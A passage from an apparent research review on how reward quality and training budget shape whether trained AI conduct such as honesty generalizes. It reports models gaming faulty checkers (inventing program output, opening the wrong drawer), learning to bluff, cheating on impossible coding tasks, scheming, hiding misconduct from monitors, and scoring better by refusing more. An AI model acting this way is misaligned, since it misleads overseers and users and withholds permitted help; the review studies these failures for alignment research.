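Some of this tolerance may also be an illusion. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but the gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have already seen MATH-500, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given the first 60% of their text. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Results on older mathematics tests therefore need confirmation on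 a newer test and with a different family of models.

Random errors also do lasting harm when the budget is limited, because they delay learning and the run may end before the policy catches up. A fixed KL penalty can make the loss permanent, as in the earlier calculation for a judge with random errors. A short run with a noisy judge could therefore leave the policy with only partly learned good conduct.

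In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared different checker errors at an equal training budget. They trained small models on sums of long decimal numbers for up to 500 steps, with 256 answers per step, and added one error at a time to an otherwise perfect checker.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
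| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

With the perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. The two words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A model that opened with "Certainly" usually worked through the problem. Once nearly all of its answers received the full reward, it had nothing more to learn from and stopped improving. A model that wrote "python" produced code and then made up the output, so rewarding the word also rewarded inventing numbers.

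The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept answers close to the right one, and accuracy leveled off. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors but the models ended up worse, apparently because this pushed them toward consistently guessing too high or too low.

In the milder cases, using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to delay progress rather than stop it at a plateau. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step, and even then the policies usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct work. A similar mix would be worth trying for conduct, where a judge-scored run could include some questions on which a program can check honesty.

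These experiments are good evidence that signal quality matters at a fixed budget. But they measured accuracy on more sums of the same kind, so we can't tell whether a faulty signal also makes the skill the model does learn less general.

### Cheap judges can be good enough

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that judge quality and policy quality were less closely linked than one might expect from the weak-signal view. Their "verifiers" are language models that apply rubrics to medical, legal and financial answers, so this report calls them judges. The researchers screened 52 models as judges and selected 12 to train Qwen3 policies with no effective KL penalty. Three stronger models served as gold judges.

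In one comparison, a policy scored 0.37 after training against GPT-oss-20B and 0.46 after training against Grok 4.20, although GPT-oss-20B agreed with the gold judges more often than Grok did. Training against Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, led to a score of 0.45. Across all the tests, training against Gemma gave 95% of the improvement possible with the best available judge. Grading with Gemma cost about $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for one of the gold judges.

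Training with the weakest judge left the smallest policy well below its starting score. An 8-billion-parameter policy also got worse when a copy of its own starting model was the judge. On hard medical questions, this copy agreed with the gold judges about as well as Gemma 4 26B did (both scored 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet it led to some of the worst results while Gemma led to some of the best. Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause, but a judge built from the same model may share the policy's mistakes and so reward them.

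As in the Meta and Yale study, agreement with the gold judges on ordinary answers only roughly predicted how training would turn out. The results also measure the quality of professional answers rather than honesty under pressure.

### The same distance with different results

The same number of training steps can move policies by different distances, so a worse reward might do harm just by moving the policy further. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in robotics by training a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. One set of runs used scores from Robometer, a judge that looks at camera images. The other used the simulator's record of which drawer had opened, which is a verifiable reward.

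| Reward | KL per decision (nats) | Change in success | Change in opening the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image judge | 2.46 | +10.0 points | +10.2 points |
| Simulator's record | 2.33 | +14.5 points | +1.9 points |

Each row averages eight runs of equal length. The policies ended up almost the same distance from the starting policy, but those trained with the image judge became much more likely to open the wrong drawer. The difference in distance is far too small to plausibly explain this.

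The cause was how the judge scored failures. Most failed attempts barely moved anything and scored very low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored 0.61 on average, close to the 0.64 for success and well above the overall average of 0.32. With a strong KL penalty, any outcome that scores above average becomes more common, so training increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The judge looked accurate overall because most failures were easy to recognize, but its scores barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one.

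A smaller budget would have limited the harm, but it would also have limited the gains. In runs from another starting policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7 when the KL divergence was 0.46 nats. At 2.15 nats, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Fixing the reward worked much better. Luo and colleagues redrew the images with the other drawers back in their original positions, so the judge could no longer give credit for moving them. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

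Policies trained by the image judge also opened the wrong drawer more often on a physical robot, with no further training. They did so in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record and 8.3% for the starting policy. This is modest generalization, because the physical setup closely matched the simulation, and the result may not apply to a language model deciding whether to admit a mistake. But it is the clearest evidence here that a reward's errors can matter even when policies train for nearly the same length of time and move nearly the same distance from the starting policy.

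### When checkable rewards teach bluffing

In the erosion version of the budget argument, long reasoning runs wear away values that a model already had. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a case in which verifiable training could plausibly do this. They asked models whether a program was correct. A model could say that the program had a bug and give an input on which it failed, which a checker could test. It could also say that the program was correct, which was a bluff if the program had a bug. This answer was rewarded without being checked.

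Suppose the reward pays $r$ for a valid example of a bug and $b$ for calling the program correct, and the model finds a valid example with probability $p$ when it tries. Looking for the bug pays more on average when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

If the model succeeds 70% of the time and $r = 1$, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.7. Training should then favor bluffing when $b$ is 0.8 and honest attempts when $b$ is 0.5. Across seven setups, including logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics, honesty did not collapse in any run that started above this threshold.

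Below the threshold, the outcome depended on the quality of the signal. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, as often as the checker would have rewarded the starting model's. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker gave more as the attempts improved. In four logic-puzzle runs that started just below the threshold, honesty under the checker dropped to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. Meanwhile, the model's success rate had risen from 77% to about 86%, enough for honesty to earn more reward than dishonesty. All four matching lottery runs collapsed.

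A longer run helped here, but only when the signal was informative. Stopping at the low point would have left the models mostly bluffing. When the reward for honest attempts was slightly lower still, or the puzzles were harder, bluffs often replaced the attempts before the models had improved enough. The researchers could avoid much of this by rewarding checked attempts generously at first and reducing the reward later.

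Rewarding bug-finding too heavily caused the opposite problem. With the ratio at 3, two programming models began labeling correct programs as faulty. They had recognized 80% and 74% of the correct programs before training, but only 45% and 52% after 100 steps. On a test with only faulty programs, this change would have looked like an improvement in honesty.

In most of the models that collapsed, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still distinguish the two kinds of logic puzzle almost perfectly. Training had changed the models' outputs without removing the relevant knowledge. The same may be true of refusals, since a model can still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing it.

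For the erosion version, these results suggest that which answers are rewarded matters more than how long the run lasts. When only answers with valid proof were rewarded, honesty in the logic puzzles stayed between 90% and 99.5% throughout. When bluffing earned more reward, honesty could collapse within tens of steps. Ordinary mathematics training has a similar flaw, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. A long run could therefore discourage a model from admitting ignorance even if reasoning itself doesn't conflict with honesty.

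The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps. Their honesty was also part of the rewarded task. The experiments do not show whether a model that learns to bluff about programs becomes less honest with a user asking about medicine, or whether thousands of steps of sound mathematics training would gradually have that effect.

### Crossing signal quality with budget

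None of these studies varied both the signal and the budget and then measured how far a value generalized. An experiment could do this with citations, since a program can check whether a cited paper exists. The good signal would reward real citations, and the poor signal would use the same program but also accept an invented paper whenever the answer called it "well known". Training the same starting model on the same questions for 200 or 2,000 steps with each signal would give four conditions.

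The test of generalization would use situations far from those in training. For instance, a user could ask a coding assistant whether its tests had passed and press it to say yes. The computer's logs would show whether the assistant told the truth, so this measurement wouldn't need a judge either.

| Signal and run | Budget view | Weak-signal view | Content and starting-point view |
|---|---|---|---|
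| Good, short | Honest about citations, little change elsewhere | Honesty already spreads to coding | Whatever these questions can teach has mostly spread |
| Good, long | Honesty spreads much further | A little better than the short run | About the same as the short run, but perhaps harder to undo |
| Poor, short | Little change elsewhere | Less honest than after the good short run | Close to the good short run while invented papers are rare |
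| Poor, long | Better than the poor short run if errors stay rare | The worst of the four | Worse if the invented papers teach the model to act like a deceiver |

The two runs with the good signal test the budget argument most directly. If honesty about coding is no better after 2,000 steps than after 200, a lack of training can't be what keeps it shallow, at least with these questions. If longer training improves it only with the good signal, the budget and weak-signal views are both partly right.

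The experimenters would need to measure the KL divergence in every cell, as Luo and colleagues did. They would also need to train several runs per cell, because in the bluffing experiments two runs that differed only in random seed could end on opposite sides of the threshold.

Testing the third view requires one more comparison, since all four cells use the same questions. The experimenters could repeat the short run with the good signal on different material, such as advising users who are tempted to invent a source. If the new material changed honesty in coding more than a tenfold increase in steps did, content would matter more than amount. Running the original four cells on mathematics, with a change of rules as the distant test, would show whether reasoning responds to budget and signal as honesty does.

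## A test that gave five percent of training to good conduct

OpenAI's study of beneficial traits, published in June 2026, is the best available test of what a small amount of judge-scored conduct training can do, though it doesn't vary signal quality and budget independently. Jagadeesh and colleagues gave two copies of one starting model the same amount of reinforcement learning. The baseline copy trained only on OpenAI's standard mix of tasks. The trait-trained copy trained on that mix for 95% of the run and on conversations that rewarded good conduct for the other 5%.

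### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The researchers chose fifteen traits they expected to support good behavior in many kinds of situations. The traits include truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. "Metacognitive transparency" means making assumptions and doubts visible so a person can inspect them, and "downside-aware planning" means spotting hazards early and preferring steps that can be undone. A few traits are closer to good manners or good work than to ethics, such as "dense usefulness", which means fitting a lot of practical help into a short answer.

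A language model wrote the training conversations, each from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, including health, law, creative writing, mathematics and national security. Its instructions called for difficult cases, with competing interests or uncertain facts, in which refusing or being agreeable would not be enough.

Each conversation had its own rubric. In one, a warehouse director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter for an important visit in 50 minutes, but changing them means updating the robots' software while most are working. The rubric rewards choosing the least risky plan, limiting any update to a few robots that are charging, setting conditions for stopping the update, and admitting the remaining risk.

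The trait-trained model learned what these rubrics rewarded. On new conversations covering seven of the fifteen traits, it scored higher than the baseline on every trait, averaging 0.607 out of 1 compared with 0.406. The baseline's weakest trait was corrigibility, at 0.264. The trait-trained model scored only 0.468 on it, so it still had much to learn.

### How far the gains spread

The more important results come from 53 tests that other teams built for other purposes. They cover lying, flattery, cheating on code, harmful advice and much else. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. With so many tests, a few differences will look significant by chance, so Jagadeesh and colleagues applied a standard correction. After the correction, 30 gains and 3 losses were significant.

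Some of the improvements appeared in situations very different from the training conversations. The model became less deceptive when using software tools, although the trait data did not target tool use. In another test, a user needed to improve a program that detects abusive comments, and the automated check used only the accuracy that the program reported. The baseline model suggested making the program report a fixed score without training anything, while the trait-trained model explained how to build a better detector.

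Other tests may be closer to the training than they look. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on the trait test correlated at 0.85 with scores on an internal test of factual accuracy and at 0.84 with scores on DeceptionBench, a public test of deception. The researchers accept that such tests may depend on a common tendency toward honesty. They consider this part of the hypothesis, because if a few tendencies lie behind many kinds of good conduct, training those tendencies should improve scores on many tests at once.

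To separate the training domains from the test domains, they trained further models with different material in the 5% share.

| Material in the 5% share | Reward | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | Trait rubrics | 44 of 53 outside tests improved, 30 significantly |
| All domains except health and science | Trait rubrics | Health and mental-health scores still improved |
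| Health only | Beneficial behavior | 17 of 19 non-health tests improved, 14 significantly |
| All twelve domains | General helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 selected tests |

The health-only run is the strongest evidence of wide transfer. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. On the test of general misalignment, the gain of 3.7 points could have been due to chance. The run's results surprised the researchers at first and partly inspired the rest of the study.

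The coding evidence is less consistent than that jump suggests. In a separate analysis in the same study, the baseline and the model trained on all twelve domains misbehaved on impossible coding tasks at almost the same rate (49.7% and 47.3%). Yet in the study's main results, the twelve-domain model was much better than the baseline at avoiding this kind of cheating. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not reconcile the two measurements, so the size of the effect on cheating is uncertain.

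The trait-trained model also improved at things that nobody was trying to teach it. Its score on the software engineering test SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 71.5% to 76.2%. Both gains were statistically significant, but its gains in competition mathematics and instruction following were not. The reported error bars reflect variation among test samples and not among repeated training runs, so they don't show whether the gains would recur if the model were trained again.

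There is no sign that the conduct training made the model less capable. But it's not obvious why replacing 5% of the standard data with conversations about fairness and caution would make a model much better at programming. Habits such as checking assumptions might help with code, and NVIDIA also found that training on general chat improved programming. Part of the difference could also be chance variation between runs, which could have affected some of the conduct scores too. Repeating each run a few times would show how large that variation is.

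### The same conversations with a different reward

The most useful control kept the same conversations and changed only what the judge rewarded. The judge scored answers for general helpfulness and for following instructions instead of using the trait rubrics. The resulting model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten representative tests of alignment, health and mental health, whereas the model trained with the trait rubrics was significantly better than the baseline on seven.

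Practice on difficult ethical conversations alone can't explain the gains, because both models saw the same prompts for the same share of the run. The difference came from what the reward favored. A budget measured in steps or compute would be the same for both models.

However, the generic reward probably differed from the rubrics in more than its aim. A rubric written for the robot conversation lists specific things to look for, while a general helpfulness score leaves the judge to decide what matters. The trait rewards may have worked better because they targeted good conduct, because they helped the judge tell good answers from bad ones more reliably, or both. A control could give the judge only a one-line definition of the trait, with no rubric for the conversation. If this worked as well as the rubrics, the reward's aim would be the likely explanation, but if it failed, the detail of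 the scoring would probably matter too.

The control also doesn't rule out a difference in how far the two policies moved. The standard mix may already have rewarded helpfulness, in which case more of that reward would have changed little. The study reports no KL divergences, so the two runs could have had equal compute budgets but very unequal KL budgets. None of the ten tests measured cheating on code, which showed the most striking transfer elsewhere in the study.

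### Refusals and real conversations

A model can look better behaved simply by refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In ordinary chats, the refusal rate nearly doubled from 1.5% to 2.7%, but remained low.

To check how much this mattered, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores only on test prompts where neither model had refused. The trait-trained model was still ahead on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that refusals don't explain the broader improvement.

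That average is more flattering than it should be, because 7 of the 20 tests are the trait tests, which closely resemble the training data. The gain averages 0.199 on those seven and only 0.061 on the other thirteen. On some important tests it disappears:

| Test | Rise in refusal rate (points) | Gain where neither model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | −1.7 | +0.218 |
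| Deceptive use of tools | +16.1 | +0.072 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | +10.6 | +0.016 |
| Scheming against developers or users | +10.2 | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | +6.2 | −0.003 |

For the last two tests, almost all of the improvement must come from cases where at least one model refused. A refusal may be right when the task invites deception, but declining a task is different from doing it honestly. A coding assistant needs to do the task honestly if it is to report truthfully that its tests never ran. The comparison is also biased because it leaves out the prompts that newly led to a refusal, and the models may have differed most on those.

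In mental-health conversations, the trait-trained model got a perfect score on a test of whether it encourages unhealthy emotional dependence, but its refusal rate rose from 7% to 40%. The score alone isn't enough to judge the model, because so many refusals might not serve a lonely person well, even if none of them encourages dependence.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Sixteen of the 53 outside tests use data from real conversations with OpenAI's products, so they should be harder to recognize. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, so the improvement isn't confined to artificial scenarios. But the average gain on the 16 tests was 3.6 points, and the overall average of 9.1 implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37. Artificial tests may exaggerate the improvement users would notice, or the real conversations may have left less room for improvement.

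Training could also teach a model to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. To check for this, the researchers had a second model, the monitor, look for misconduct in transcripts that included the first model's reasoning. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of good cases it correctly passed, so a perfect score was 1. With the trait-trained model, the score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the scheming test and rose slightly on the other two tests, which suggests that this model was, if anything, easier to monitor.

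This isn't guaranteed for other kinds of conduct training. Khursheed and colleagues trained models on a constitution and then rewarded them for cheating on code. On one set of software tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheating than of the original model's. The constitution-trained models seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to recognize.

### Resistance to pressure

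The study tested persistence in two ways. One was to instruct the model before a conversation to play a harmful character, such as a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance. The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health tests.

| Instruction | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
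| Be a careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

When given the bad medical character, the baseline lost almost two thirds of its score and the trait-trained model lost about a quarter. Both models improved by about the same amount when asked to be careful, so the trait-trained model hadn't become less responsive to instructions in general. It resisted harmful instructions more than helpful ones, which is what developers would want.

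The resistance was uneven. On OpenAI's internal version of HealthBench, the bad medical character still lowered the trait-trained model's score by 0.26, compared with 0.34 for the baseline. All five tests concerned subjects that the trait data covered. The model maintained its good conduct under pressure in these familiar domains, but whether it would do so in an unfamiliar one is unknown.

In the other test of persistence, harmful fine-tuning, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how much the models' scores fell.

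| Test | Drop without prior reinforcement learning | Drop after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice nearly as well as the other model, but its other conduct worsened much less. The constitution-trained models showed a similar pattern when later rewards conflicted with their rules.

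The comparison can't show that the trait data was responsible, because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. The two models therefore differed by the whole run, not just the 5% of it that used trait data. (Khursheed and colleagues mistakenly describe this baseline as having had equal compute.) OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind may make some conduct harder to dislodge.

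That possibility matters for the budget argument because, if the standard mix alone produced the same resistance, the protection would come from the amount of reinforcement learning, even when most of it had little to do with conduct. That result would also be evidence against the erosion version, according to which long training on other tasks wears values away. If the standard mix gave no protection, the resistance would be due to the small share of trait data. Applying the same harmful fine-tuning to the baseline from the main experiment would settle this, since that baseline already had the right amount of training.

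Good conduct before fine-tuning doesn't seem to be enough to prevent misalignment afterward. In *Alignment Pretraining*, four models with different pretraining data all became broadly misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. One had seen extra text about well-behaved AI and started with a low rate of misalignment, but this gave it no meaningful protection. Reinforcement learning may add something that better pretraining data doesn't. The models and tests were different, so this is only a hint.

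### How large was five percent?

The total amount of conduct training depends on the length of the run as well as the 5% share. The study's graphs run to step 200. If 5% of each step went to trait conversations, the total was equal to 10 full steps of conduct training, compared with the 400 steps in which DeepSeek used preference rewards.

The number of answers depends on the batch size, which Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report. Ten full steps would contain 5,120 answers at DeepSeek's batch size and about 41,000 at the batch size NVIDIA used in the main stage for Nemotron 3 Super. OpenAI would have needed more than 20,000 answers per step to reach 204,800, the most that DeepSeek's preference phase could have used. That would be a very large batch, but it isn't impossible with OpenAI's computing resources.

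Spreading the trait data over the run may also have made it more effective than using it in ten consecutive steps. If every step included some, the policy had up to 200 chances to try new answers using what it had already learned. The other 95% of each step might have helped by keeping the policy from drifting into odd behavior that only the trait judge scored highly, much as mixing tasks made NVIDIA's training more stable.

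The study also leaves out the KL setting and the identity of the judge. We therefore know the conduct training's share of the run but not how many answers it used, how far it moved the model or how accurate its scores were. We also don't know what the standard mix contained. If it already included a lot of safety training, the baseline's conduct budget was well above zero, and the 5% was added to that.

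### Related results from other researchers

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. The nearest parallel is *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), which started with a model trained to be helpful but not safe. Fine-tuning it on two kinds of harmful request, harassment and illegal activity, made it safer across a broad set of categories, including ones that the researchers had removed from the training data. The effect appeared with every constitution they used, though some generalized better than others. This agrees with OpenAI's result, although the transfer was between safety categories and not from medicine to code.

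Khursheed and colleagues had more mixed results with an openly available model. Their model lied less often on MASK, a public honesty test on which scores had improved in OpenAI's study, after it was trained to imitate good answers. But after 60 further steps of judge-scored training on the constitution, it lied almost as often as it had originally. Two of their three constitution-trained models also took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in a test of AI agents under pressure. A short judge-scored run evidently doesn't always spread good conduct, even when the judge checks for honesty and harm avoidance.

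They also tried something similar to OpenAI's mixture, but with most of each training step rewarding cheating on code. About a quarter of each step went to questions scored against the constitution, some of them about not gaming a measure. This didn't offset the reward for cheating, and the models cheated on coding tests just as much as they did without those questions. In OpenAI's run, 5% worked alongside a standard mix that was not designed to reward misconduct. The constitution questions were also single exchanges, unlike the long coding tasks, so better-matched material might have helped.

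OpenAI's approach also hasn't been compared directly with Anthropic's constitution-based training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. A comparison could use the same starting model and budget for both methods, then run the same tests on situations far from either method's training data.

### Consequences for the three views

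The undertraining argument holds that conduct generalizes widely only after sustained optimization. A gain on 44 of 53 outside tests from 5% of a 200-step run is hard to reconcile with this, and the transfer from health to other domains makes it harder still. A defender of the argument could reply that many tests improved, but only to a limited extent. The trait-trained model still scored below 0.5 for corrigibility, and a larger share of training might have raised that score much more.

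This reply is reasonable because the researchers never varied the share of training given to good conduct. Runs with 1%, 5% and 25% would show whether outside scores level off early or keep rising. By the end of the existing run, the model had gained about 20 points on the trait test and 9 on the outside tests, so a bit less than half of the gain carried over, if we treat the different scales as comparable. The researchers also tested the models during the run, so they could check whether the fraction that carried over was still growing at step 200, as the budget argument predicts.

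The results fit the weak-signal view fairly well. Detailed rubrics improved scores on tests with different graders, and the health improvements were largest for factual accuracy and avoiding errors, which suggests that the policy wasn't just learning to score higher with its judge. But the study did not compare an accurate judge with a poor one. The run was also too short, at 200 steps, to rule out later problems. Policies in the experiments with planted biases took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting a judge's bias toward self-praise.

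The results most clearly support the view that content and starting point matter most, at least the part about content. Changing the reward on the same conversations removed the measurable benefit, and rewarding good behavior in medicine improved conduct elsewhere, as the persona selection model would predict. The starting point was the same throughout, so the study can't show how much of the effect depended on it. A smaller model, or one with less exposure to careful medical advice, might have responded quite differently.

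Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest how the amount of training could also matter. Pretraining may teach a model many characters, a few steps of imitation may bring one out shallowly, and reinforcement learning may then entrench it. On this account, a modest amount of training could be enough to make good conduct broad, and more would make it harder to undo. Their fine-tuning result fits this idea but doesn't test it, because it lacks a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning.

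The study also can't show whether values generalize less well than reasoning, since it didn't give a reasoning reward the same share of training. A matching experiment would devote 5% of a run to mathematics problems with a reliable checker, include no other mathematics, and measure the effect on science and programming. If reasoning generalized much further than good conduct had, unequal budgets couldn't fully explain the difference, because the budgets would have been the same. If the two generalized about equally well, the budget argument would be more plausible than it is now, though poorer judges or less suitable material could still explain why developers get shallower results on conduct.
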